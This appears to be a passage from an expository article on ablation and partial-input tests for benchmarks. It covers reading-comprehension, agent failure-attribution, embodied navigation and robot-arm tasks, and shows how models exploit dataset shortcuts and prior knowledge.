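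Sugawara and colleagues classed a question as hard if the model scored zero when it saw only the question's first two words, and if the sentence in the text most similar to the question did not contain the answer. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions were hard by this definition, and the model's F1 score on them was 45.2. They advised against simply discarding the easy questions, since filtering can introduce new biases. They also found that hard questions can be flawed. Of the 30 they read from QAngaroo, a dataset built automatically from a database of facts, 13 could not reasonably be answered from the text.

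### Two-step questions that take one step

Designers wrote multi-hop questions to make a single paragraph insufficient. HotpotQA, a widely used collection, gives a model ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Two of them should both be necessary to answer the question, and the other eight are distractors. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako Yokokala reserve was established to protect. The intended solution has two steps:

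1. The paragraph about the reserve reveals that it protects bonobos.
2. The paragraph about bonobos reveals that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, pointed out that only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal. A model can find the former name in that paragraph without using any information about the reserve's purpose.

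To see how common this was, Min and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine two of them. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.8. They also gave people 200 questions of the bonobo type with one of the two necessary paragraphs hidden. These people scored 82.1, compared with 87.4 for others who saw all ten paragraphs. Min and colleagues then read 100 such questions and judged that only 27 required two steps. In 35 cases the distractors were too weak, as with the bonobos, and in 26 the question contained more clues than it needed. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, found a related weakness in models built to combine paragraphs. Several leading systems got the full question right but failed many of the simpler questions it was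 made of.

Better distractors helped only modestly. Min and colleagues chose new ones that were especially likely to mislead their model, and its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained the model with similar distractors, its score rose to 60.1. Testing the new distractors only on the original model would have made them look like a successful fix.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, started from the other end and assembled multi-step questions out of single-step ones. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability r. Working through all k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ, so skipping to the end pays off whenever r is larger than pᵏ. If p is 0.9 and there are four steps, doing all the work succeeds 66% of the time, and a model that can guess the last step 70% of the time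 has no reason to bother. Trivedi and colleagues tried to push r down as follows:

1. They took single-step questions from five existing datasets and paired them wherever the answer to one appeared in the wording of another.
2. They blanked out that answer in the second question and gave it to a trained model, along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the model could still find the answer, they dropped the question. Only 26.5% of second questions survived.
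3. They gave the first question to a model with no paragraph at all, and dropped it if the model could answer.
4. They linked the surviving pairs into chains of two to four steps, which crowd workers turned into natural questions. The distractors came from paragraphs that answered other single-step questions, so that they would not look different from the useful ones.

The bonobo question would probably fail at step 2, because with "bonobo" blanked out it asks for the former name of an animal, and there is only one animal to choose.

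A model limited to one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue, and a question-only model scored 19.6 and 4.6. The lower scores on MuSiQue partly reflect a harder test in general, since the best model with all the paragraphs scored only 49.8. But the filter also lowered scores, since the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 without it. Keeping the training and test questions apart had a larger effect. Trivedi and colleagues made sure that the two sets shared no single-step questions, answers or paragraphs. When they split the questions at random instead, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5.

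### Models that already know the answer

MuSiQue's filters used models that had little world knowledge by current standards. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models questions from several datasets without the passages. GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions and 27% of the MuSiQue questions exactly right. The question-only model of 2021 had an F1 score of only 4.6 on MuSiQue, even though F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

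The result also depends on whether the experimenter lets the model guess. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model without the source text answered none of the HotpotQA questions correctly when it was not guessing, but 67% when it gave its best guess. With the text, it answered 86% correctly. On two other benchmarks, one of them on financial figures, the model had almost no usable knowledge of the answers. Experimenters should ask for a best guess, because if the model declines to answer, a test that can be answered without the text will appear to require it.

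In 2018, a high question-only score usually pointed to a flaw in the dataset, such as too few plausible answers or a word that gave the answer away. A current model may also know the fact from ordinary training text or have seen the question itself. Fang and colleagues treat correct answers without the passage as a sign of leakage, but a model can know where a famous person was born without having seen the test. All of these explanations weaken the score as evidence of reading, but they require different fixes. Rebalancing the answers removes statistical cues but does not stop a model from using facts it already knows. Using documents that no model has seen solves that problem, though the cues can remain.

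A score raised by prior knowledge can still partly measure reading. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents in several languages, models averaged 73% with the document and 31% without it. They could answer from memory that the target year for a malaria goal was 2030, but not that a document listed two obstacles. Assuming they also got the 31% right when they had the document, they answered about 61% of the remaining questions by reading, which is a better estimate of their reading than 73%.

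Fang and colleagues' system finds the sentences that support an answer and rewrites them to contradict what models have learned, such as by replacing Dubai with Mars. Most models' scores fell, by as much as 30% for DeepSeek-V3 on HotpotQA. Memorisation may not explain the entire drop, because a passage about Mars also tests whether a model will accept an implausible text.

### Training a probe on the test set

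Withholding the passage shows which questions a model can already answer without it, but not which ones it could learn to answer from patterns in the test. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure what a model could learn this way. They built it for benchmarks with images or video, so they remove those instead of a passage.

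The method is k-fold cross-validation, usually with k = 5. The designer splits the test questions into five groups and trains a language model on the text and correct answers of four of them. The model then answers the fifth group, still without pictures. Repeating this for each group gives every question a score from a model that was not trained on it. This bias score, s(x), is the probability the model assigned to the correct option, or the accuracy of its estimate when the answer is a number. The average over all questions shows how much of the benchmark a model could answer without the pictures. The same model's score before training shows how much it could already answer, and subtracting it gives the gain from training on the test questions.

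| Benchmark | Score without pictures, before training | After training on the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with large gains, are generated from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them. MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge, has few such patterns. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, which suggests that it relied mostly on prior knowledge.

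Brown and colleagues fit a probe to the test set to audit a benchmark before release, not to measure any model's performance. A critic could object that the probe will find patterns no deployed model would use, since an honest developer does not train on test answers. Brown and colleagues say a model can learn the same patterns without seeing the test. They trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, about different rooms, and its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. This evidence answers the objection well for benchmarks built from templates, because developers can generate similar training data. It is weaker for a pattern that exists only in one particular set of test questions, because such training would not teach that pattern.

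A designer can respond to a high bias score by rewriting the question, varying the answers, removing the question or accepting the bias. For VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand that removed 54% of the questions. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automated version, which repeatedly removes the questions with the highest bias scores and retests the rest, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The hand-written filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

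### Auditing the judges of agent runs

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) applied partial-input tests to benchmarks in which a model reads the record of a failed agent run and names the step or agent at fault. The model should have to compare steps to do this. For example, in one run an agent declares that a book is ready to be put away, and only an earlier step shows that the agent never found it.

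In one of the benchmarks, Who&When Pro, the designers inserted an error into each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation. On 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, it picked the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, given the whole record, was right 58.8% of the time. In these runs the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error, so an even simpler method, choosing the last step with any reasoning, was right in 310 of them.

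To test whether judges use the cue, Xu and Gao wrote plausible reasoning into the empty steps after the error and left the error unchanged. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Two smaller models trained on the benchmark's own labels, which had scored at least 99.7%, lost between 31 and 99 points. This supports Brown and colleagues' reply to their critics, since the smaller models had learned an accidental pattern in how the benchmark was built from runs of other tasks.

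On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 82 correct out of 163. They agreed on only 36 of those. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%), so the tie depended on the mix of errors the designers chose. On a third benchmark, Aegis, blaming every agent in the conversation earned almost the same partial-credit score as GPT-4.1 (49.2 against 50.0). When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the right agents, GPT-4.1 was correct 20.7% of the time, and blaming every agent was correct 1.5% of the time.

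## Embodied tasks solved without vision or without language

In an embodied task, an agent perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space. It usually receives images and text, and designers intend it to need both. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested whether agents that move through simulated homes need both by removing one input, as the reading-comprehension studies had done. At the time, researchers mostly compared such agents with one that moved at random or always gave the most common answer. Agents with one input removed scored much higher than these simple baselines, and one of them outscored the model that received both.

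### Three benchmarks with inputs set to zero

The study covered three benchmarks:

- Room-to-Room uses photographs of real homes, taken from fixed points between which the agent can hop. A crowd worker has described a route in English, and the agent must follow it to its end.
- IQUAD asks about simulated kitchens. The questions are whether an object is present, how many there are, or whether one object is inside another. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk also made a navigation test from it, in which the agent must approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave.
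- Embodied Question Answering comes from Das, Datta and colleagues (2018), in *Embodied Question Answering*. The agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to find the car before it can see the answer.

At each step t, a navigating agent M chooses an action from four inputs:

aₜ = M(Vₜ, L, aₜ₋₁; W)

Vₜ is the current image, L is the text, aₜ₋₁ is the agent's previous action, and W lists the moves now available, which would exclude going forward if the agent were facing a wall. To remove vision or language, the researchers replaced the numbers that encode it with zeros, leaving the network's size and structure unchanged. They then trained each reduced agent separately with the original developers' code, so the zeros were a familiar input at test time.

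The table gives the percentage of navigation attempts that succeeded. "New" homes and kitchens did not appear in training.

| Agent | Room-to-Room, familiar homes | Room-to-Room, new homes | Kitchens, familiar | Kitchens, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 27.1 | 19.6 | 77.7 | 18.1 |
| Without vision | 23.0 | 22.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Without language | 21.2 | 16.6 | 35.6 | 7.5 |
| Without either | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
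| Simple rule | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

In Room-to-Room, the simple rule was to pick a random direction and take up to five steps forward. In the kitchens, it was to take 100 random actions.

In unfamiliar Room-to-Room homes, the agent without vision did 2.5 percentage points better than the full model. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk suggest that homes vary so much that images of a new one added more noise than useful information. The agent without vision still failed on most routes, so the directions alone were far from enough. But the full model beat the simple rule by only about three points, and the agent could match that gain without seeing anything.

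The navigation part of Embodied Question Answering had a similar weakness. When agents started 30 actions from the target, the full model stopped 4.17 metres from it on average, and the agent without the question stopped 4.11 metres from it. When they started 10 actions away, even an agent with neither images nor text finished slightly closer than the full model.

### Regularities in routes, rooms and answers

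An agent without vision can make some sense of an instruction such as "walk past the bar and turn right" because it can tell from the available moves when it has reached a wall. The training routes were also sensible paths, so they rarely turned right and then immediately left, and most had a similar number of forward steps. An agent that knew only its previous action and the available moves learned enough of these patterns to beat the simple rule in both navigation tests.

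An agent can also rely on the layout of a room instead of the instruction. In familiar kitchens, the agent without language succeeded 35.6% of the time, although it could not know which of the three appliances to approach. In new kitchens, its success rate fell to 7.5%. If the three appliances were equally common targets, an agent that always went to the fridge would succeed about a third of the time, so the score in familiar kitchens is consistent with an agent that had learned to find one appliance.

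The researchers gave the question-answering models ideal visual information to study answering separately from navigation. This was the last five images along the correct route for Embodied Question Answering, and a map of every object in the kitchen for IQUAD. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in new houses and kitchens.

| Model | Embodied Question Answering | IQUAD |
|---|---|---|
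| Full model | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Question only | 48.8 | 41.7 |
| Visual information only | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Most common answer | 19.8 | 41.7 |

In Embodied Question Answering, a model given only the question scored 29 points higher than always giving the most common answer, and adding the images raised the score by only another 15. Many questions had one dominant answer. For example, half of the bathtubs in the colour questions were grey. A model given only the images could also narrow down the answer by picking out a striking colour or recognising the type of room.

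IQUAD's designers placed objects at random, so the same question had different answers in different kitchens and a model could not learn to answer from the question alone. Guessing is right half the time on the two types of yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time on counts from 0 to 3, which averages 41.7%. The question-only model scored 41.7%, and the model with only the map did barely better. The full model's 88.3% is therefore strong evidence that it combined the question with the scene. However, the random placement did not remove shortcuts from the navigation test drawn from the same benchmark, where an agent still benefited from having learned where appliances tend to be.

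### The same data with different training

The result for agents without vision came from a training method called teacher forcing. The trainer moves the agent along the correct route whatever action it predicts, so the agent never experiences the consequences of a mistake. In the alternative, student forcing, the agent follows its own predictions and learns which action would have put it on the shortest path to the goal. The agent sees more of each home this way.

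Thomason, Gordon and Bisk repeated the Room-to-Room experiment with student forcing, and the order reversed. In new homes, the full model reached 21.8%, the agent without vision 13.9%, the agent without language 13.3% and the agent with neither 3.2%. The routes and instructions were the same, so the result of a removal test depends on the training method as well as the data.

Student forcing did not remove the shortcut from the benchmark. The full model's score rose by only about two points, and most of the reversal came from the agent without vision, whose score fell by more than eight. That agent's earlier score of 22.1% was still slightly higher than the full model's best score in new homes. A designer who trained only with student forcing would have concluded that Room-to-Room required vision. It is safer to compare the full model with the strongest reduced agent that any reasonable training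 method produces.

### Answering questions blindfolded

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) compared question-only models with the complete agents of the time, which had to find the object themselves. Their main model averaged the question's word embeddings and passed the result to a linear classifier. An even simpler method found the same question, or the most similar one, in the training set and gave its most common answer.

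| Method | Starting 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best navigating agent | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Question only, averaged words | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Question only, lookup | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Most common answer | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The best agent beat the question-only model only when the agent started very close to the object. The lookup worked because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in training. The model scored highest on questions about colour and location, at 53% and 52%. It scored only 9% on questions such as what stands next to an object, because these questions were rare in training and had more varied answers.

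Das and colleagues had tried to remove predictable questions by dropping those whose answers had a normalised entropy below 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the answer never changes and 1 means all answers are equally common. This threshold is lenient because, with the usual normalisation, a question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is correct 88% of the time.

Anand and colleagues concluded that existing agents were not using the environment effectively. Vision could help somewhat in ideal conditions, since a model given images from the correct route scored 56.5%. Agents that had to navigate themselves lost more through poor navigation than they gained from vision.

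*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) replied that the blindfolded model navigates at random, whereas other agents get closer to the object, which makes their answers more credible. This is only a partial defence, because an agent asked about a car's colour may reach the car, where it could see the colour, and still give the most common colour for cars. Repainting the car and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test. The paper's improved agent also answered only 48.8% of questions correctly when it started 50 actions away from the object.

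### Continuous movement and household chores

Later designers began to publish these removal tests with their benchmarks. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) transferred Room-to-Room's routes to 3D models of the same homes. The agent moved 25 centimetres or turned 15 degrees at a time, instead of hopping between fixed points. A route of four to six hops became about 56 actions, and the agent could get stuck on furniture. Its camera supplied colour images and depth, the distance to each visible surface.

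| Agent | Success in new homes (%) |
|---|---|
| Full baseline | 20 |
| Without the instruction | 17 |
| Without colour images | 17 |
| Without depth | 4 |
| Without any vision | 0 |
| Random actions | 3 |
| Random direction, then straight ahead | 3 |

In Room-to-Room, fixed points kept agents on walkable paths, and an agent could succeed 16.3% of the time without vision by walking straight ahead. Moving the task to continuous space eliminated this shortcut, because an agent without vision could not avoid obstacles and never reached the goal.

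The shortcut that needed no language still worked, since an agent that never received the directions scored 17%, only three points below the full agent. Krantz and colleagues attribute this to regularities that the two benchmarks' routes share. An agent that can walk through a home without colliding, and stops after a typical distance, will sometimes end up in the right place. A stronger model with more elaborate training later reached 32%. Comparing that with the earlier 17% would probably overstate how much the instructions help, because a stronger model might also do better without them.

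*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) tests vision and language on household chores in simulated rooms. Each chore comes with a goal, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and with step-by-step instructions. The agent must operate objects as well as move, and an average demonstration takes 50 actions. Shridhar and colleagues trained versions of their agent without vision, without language, with the goal but not the steps, and with the steps but not the goal.

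| Agent | Whole tasks completed, familiar rooms (%) | Whole tasks completed, new rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and steps | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Steps only | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Goal only | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Without language | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Without vision | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The paper concluded that the tasks require both vision and language. The evidence is reasonable in familiar rooms but very weak in new ones, where success rates of 0.5% and 0.2% on 1,529 tests amount to about eight and three successes. When the full agent almost always fails, reduced agents will fail too, whether or not the benchmark contains shortcuts. People completed 91% of the tasks, so the tasks were feasible.

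In a second experiment, Shridhar and colleagues moved the agent through the correct actions up to a particular part of the task, then let it do that part alone. The results show how much success on individual parts the low scores for whole tasks could hide. The scores for individual parts also penalise detours.

| Part of the task | Familiar rooms, with language | Familiar rooms, without | New rooms, with language | New rooms, without |
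|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat an object | 85 | 87 | 88 | 86 |
| Cool an object | 87 | 89 | 94 | 75 |
| Put an object down | 80 | 71 | 51 | 31 |
| Go to a place | 49 | 28 | 21 | 17 |
| Pick up an object | 32 | 22 | 20 | 9 |
| Average of all eight parts | 67 | 59 | 45 | 30 |

An agent standing at a microwave with a potato in its hand hardly needs instructions. Microwaves look much alike, and the agent operates them the same way whatever it is heating. Instructions help far more when the agent has to decide where to go and what to pick up. A task has an average of 7.5 parts like these, so an agent can have shortcuts for several of them and still fail the task.

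The agent did no better with both the goal and the step-by-step instructions than with the steps alone, and it almost never succeeded with just the goal. It apparently took its plan from the text, so the steps would reveal much of the answer in a benchmark meant to test planning. Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kind of text, which differs from changing the instructions given to an agent that is already trained.

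### Removing parts of a conversation

Researchers can remove information more selectively from a conversation than from a single instruction, because each message can contain a different piece of information. In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) recorded 2,050 conversations between pairs of people looking for a room in the Room-to-Room homes. Both people knew a hint, such as that the room contains a plant, but it matched two to four rooms in the house. The Navigator moved and asked questions, and the Oracle, who could see the next five hops of the shortest path, answered in words.

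In about 5% of the conversations, the Navigator found the room without asking any questions. The hint always matched more than one room, so these were lucky guesses.

The agent had to continue from some point in a recorded conversation. Thomason, Murray and colleagues trained versions of the agent on less and less of the dialogue and measured how many metres closer each came to the goal. They used student forcing because of earlier problems with teacher forcing. The table shows the results in new homes for the training routes that worked best, which mixed human and computed paths.

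| Information available to the agent | Progress (metres) |
|---|---|
| Images, hint and all previous dialogue | 2.35 |
| Images, hint, last question and last answer | 2.27 |
| Images, hint and last answer | 2.05 |
| Images and hint | 1.90 |
| Images only | 1.74 |
| Hint and all previous dialogue, no images | 1.40 |
| Neither images nor language | 0.52 |

Only the agent given the whole dialogue did significantly better than the one given just the images and the hint. But its advantage over agents given the last answer, or the last question and answer, was not statistically significant. The older messages may have contained little that the agent needed. In 100 conversations that the researchers read closely, only 3.5% contained a message that depended on an earlier exchange. Removing messages from this dataset is therefore a poor way to test whether an agent remembers a conversation.

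In familiar homes, the agent with only images progressed 5.72 metres and the agent with the whole dialogue progressed 5.92 metres, a difference that was also not significant. The researchers think the image-only agent had memorised the homes. Testing only in familiar homes would have made the dialogue look almost useless.

### Chores with a Commander and a Follower

In *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), pairs of people completed more than 3,000 sessions of household chores in simulated rooms, from making coffee to preparing breakfast. One person, the Commander, knew the task and its remaining steps, had a map, and could look up where objects were, but could not touch anything. The other, the Follower, could move and handle objects but did not know the task. They could communicate only by typing.

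The dataset supports three benchmarks, which give the agent very different amounts of this information:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution from Dialogue History | The messages, actions and images up to some point in a session | Make the changes that the human Follower made next |
| Trajectory from Dialogue | All the messages from the whole session, at the start | Complete the entire task |
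| Two-Agent Task Completion | Images only, though the agent playing the Commander can look up the task | Exchange the information and complete the task |

Only Two-Agent Task Completion requires an agent to ask for anything. In the other benchmarks, the human Follower has already asked the questions and the human Commander has answered them. Trajectory from Dialogue even gives the agent answers to questions that arose halfway through the original session. A high score on it would show that an agent can use a conversation, but not that it can recognize what information it lacks.

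Padmakumar and colleagues adapted the Episodic Transformer, an ALFRED agent. On the Execution from Dialogue History task, its basic version completed 5.0% of test cases in new rooms. A version without language completed 4.2%, a version without vision 2.0%, and random actions 1.9%. In familiar rooms, the version without language completed 5.9%, more than the basic version's 4.8%. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledged that their models gained little from the language. The random agent's successes were mostly very short cases, such as placing an object on a countertop.

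On Trajectory from Dialogue, the agent completed 0.2% of the tasks in new rooms, too few for removal tests to be useful. For Two-Agent Task Completion, the researchers spent about 150 hours writing rules for both roles. The resulting agents completed 24.4% of the sessions, including more than half of the coffee tasks. The rule-based Commander sent action names and the screen positions to click instead of conversing, and the Follower executed them. A benchmark that scores only the final state of the room gives this exchange the same score as a conversation in ordinary language that leads to the same state.

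In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) examined whether agents used the answers in TEACh's dialogues. They selected tasks, about a quarter of the validation cases, in which the human Follower had taken a needed object out of something closed, such as a cabinet. A person would normally have to ask where such an object was. They then counted how often three agents succeeded, and how often the agents succeeded by using the answer.

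| Agent | Success, familiar rooms (%) | Success, new rooms (%) | Success using the answer, either kind of room (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic Transformer | 9.0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| FILM | 9.6 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Symbiote | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the Commander says that the fork is in the cabinet to the left of the refrigerator, an agent that takes a different fork from the table still passes, because the scorer checks only whether the task's conditions hold. A success is grounded if the agent obtained the needed fact in the way the test intended, and none of the recorded successes was grounded.

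The numbers don't establish that the agents were ignoring the language, as Min, Zhu and colleagues infer. An agent might understand the answer but fail to reach the cabinet or open it, and these agents failed at most things. Taking the fork on the table may also be sensible if any fork will do. To test whether an agent uses the answer, a designer would have to remove the other forks or count only the one in the cabinet as correct.

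They also found that Execution from Dialogue History rewards imitation of the human Follower's habits. More than a third of the human demonstrations included needless changes that the scorer required. For example, an agent that made coffee but left the machine on would fail if the person had switched it off. The Episodic Transformer, which learned by copying human actions, put an object down and picked the same one up again in 45 to 47% of tasks, compared with 28% for people. FILM, which plans in terms of larger goals, never did this.

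Some cases are also easy because the person has already completed most of the task, leaving little to do except put an object down. In new rooms, FILM completed 10.2% of the cases in Execution from Dialogue History but only 2.9% of the full tasks in Trajectory from Dialogue. The Episodic Transformer completed 7.8% and 0.5%, respectively.

### The benchmarks since

The agents in these early studies are far weaker than current ones, and their absolute scores quickly became outdated. By 2021, according to Padmakumar and colleagues, the Episodic Transformer completed 38.2% of ALFRED's tasks in familiar rooms and 8.6% in new ones, while the original agent had completed at most 4% and 0.5%. Removal tests would be much more informative at the higher success rates, because removing an input could lower the score by more.

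Embodied question answering moved away from templated questions. OpenEQA, which Meta released in 2024, has more than 1,600 questions written by people. Meta reported scores of 48.5% for GPT-4V and 85.9% for people. In *OpenEQA*, Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without images. Models with vision were clearly better at recognising and locating objects, but even with human-written questions, they scored close to the blind model in other categories.

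Comparisons with blind language models have since become routine, for example in *Beyond the Destination* (2025) and *SAW-Bench* (2026). As in the reading tests, a high blind score may reflect only general knowledge, such as what kitchens usually contain.

*DarkQA* (2025) gradually removed visual information by darkening the images in part of OpenEQA. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% to 66.8%, while people's fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. *DarkQA* presents this as evidence that darkness harms embodied question answering, but it's odd that the model did so much better than people on the darkened images. It may have extracted detail from dark pixels that people could not see on a screen, or it may have answered many questions from general knowledge. Running the same questions with completely black images would help distinguish these explanations.

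*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct successor to the blindfold study. It tested a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by sending it through simulated houses to find an object and then asking it multiple-choice questions about the correct route. The agent never reached its target in 200 episodes. It moved about a metre on average and usually got stuck, partly because the test stopped it after eight steps without a change of position. It still answered 45.5% of the 800 questions correctly.

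| Information available to the model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.0 |
| Answer options only | 39.0 |
| Question, options and name of the target's room | 45.4 |
| Question, options and the agent's own images | 45.5 |
| Question, options and selected images from the correct route | 57.4 |

The blind model and the navigating agent nearly tied because gains with images on some types of question offset losses on others. On questions about whether an object was present, the score fell from 57.5% without images to 40.7% with the agent's own images. On questions about whether an object had disappeared from view, it rose from 36.3% without images to 61.8% with them. The blind model also received the name of the target's room, which the navigating agent's question did not include.

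The model scored 12 points higher with images from the correct route than with the agent's own images. Garg and colleagues attribute this gap to evidence that the agent never gathered, but some of the gap may come from another leak. On questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, the number of images supplied often matched the number of rooms, so counting the images would answer 59.5% of these questions correctly. The model's score on them rose from 32.8% with the agent's own images to 68.1% with those from the correct route, which accounts for about 40 of the roughly 95 additional correct answers.

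## Changing the instruction given to a trained agent

In 2018, researchers trained some navigation agents without ever giving them directions. Researchers can instead train an agent with instructions and change them only at test time. This shows whether that particular agent uses its instructions, whereas training without them shows how much of a benchmark an agent could solve without them.

Most studies make one of four edits, which the toast instruction can illustrate:

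- Blanking replaces the whole instruction with an empty string. A variant uses a generic command such as "do something".
- Masking a word class replaces every word of one kind, such as nouns or colours, with a placeholder.
- Shuffling keeps all the words but puts them in a random order.
- Swapping gives the agent another valid task in the same scene, such as "Put the toast on the green plate in the dining room."

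When the instruction is blanked, masked or shuffled, the scorer still checks the original task. When it is swapped for another, checking both the original and the new task is useful, because an agent that completes the original has clearly ignored the new instruction, while one that completes neither may have tried to follow it and failed.

### Masking words in Room-to-Room

*Which way is 'right'?* (Hahn, Raj and Rehg, 2023) masked words in the Room-to-Room directions. Two of its three agents, VLN-BERT and AirBert, rank up to 30 complete routes and pick the one that best matches the directions. The third, Recurrent VLN-BERT, chooses one step at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts in new homes.

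| Change to the directions | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90 | 66.45 | 62.75 |
| Nouns masked | 43.68 | 49.94 | 43.93 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.56 | 65.82 | 54.66 |
| "Left" and "right" exchanged | 56.07 | 66.03 | 46.70 |

VLN-BERT lost 12 points without nouns and almost nothing without "left" and "right". Swapping those two words, which would send a person the wrong way, made no difference to the agent. Its success fell to 30.23% when all the language was masked, so it was using the directions, but mainly for the names of objects and rooms. Hahn and colleagues suggest this is because a route-ranking agent sees the whole route in advance. If the directions mention a piano and only one route passes a piano, the agent can choose that route without using the turns.

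Recurrent VLN-BERT, which can't look ahead, lost 8 points when the two direction words were missing and 16 when they were wrong. An agent that uses directions should show this pattern, because a wrong direction does more harm than a missing one.

Masking one class of words at a time can understate what words other than nouns contribute. Masking any one of adjectives, verbs or direction words cost VLN-BERT at most 0.3 points. Yet with only the nouns masked, it still did 13 points better than with no language at all, so the remaining words probably duplicate information that the nouns supply. The 30.23% may also overstate what the agent can do without language. A search had already produced the list of routes, and if that search used the unmasked directions, the list would contain information from them.

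Hahn and colleagues then trained VLN-BERT to reject routes with their images out of order and to fill in masked direction words. Its success rate with normal instructions rose to 60.62%, and exchanging "left" and "right" now lowered it by 3 points. Adding 6,000 generated instructions with many turns and few objects had almost no effect.

### Robot arms without a usable instruction

Much of the recent evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. It has Spatial, Object and Goal suites, as well as a Long suite of multi-step tasks.

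In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instructions and other conditions for ten models. Rewording the instructions did less harm than almost any other change. OpenVLA-OFT's score, for example, fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. The model might have understood the new wording, matched a few keywords or ignored the text. Keyword matching was unlikely because some rewordings replaced the keywords, for example by calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food". The team then tested blank instructions to see whether the models were ignoring the text.

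When Fei and colleagues blanked the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they blacked out all the camera images, the models they tested almost never succeeded.

In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" for two other models, π0 and π0.5. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from all three models. The table gives success rates in percent. The OpenVLA-OFT figures come from Fang and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhan and colleagues.

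| Model and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, original | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, none | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0, original | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0, "do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| π0.5, original | 95.4 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| π0.5, "do something" | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |

All three models did far worse on Goal than on the other suites. Fei and colleagues had reported a significant drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, but the later measurements consistently showed the sharpest drop on Goal.

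Shuffling the words in the instruction had little effect. π0's success rate fell from 94% to 89%, and π0.5 did as well as before. This is weak evidence that the models ignore language, because the words often identify the task in any order, as in "stove the on turn". To test whether a robot uses word order, a designer would need pairs of instructions that contain the same words but describe different tasks, such as "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup".

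### Asking for a different object

Fei and colleagues also changed the instruction to name a different object in the scene, and success fell almost to zero. In one run, the instruction was to fetch the butter, but the arm fetched the alphabet soup, as in the scene's original task.

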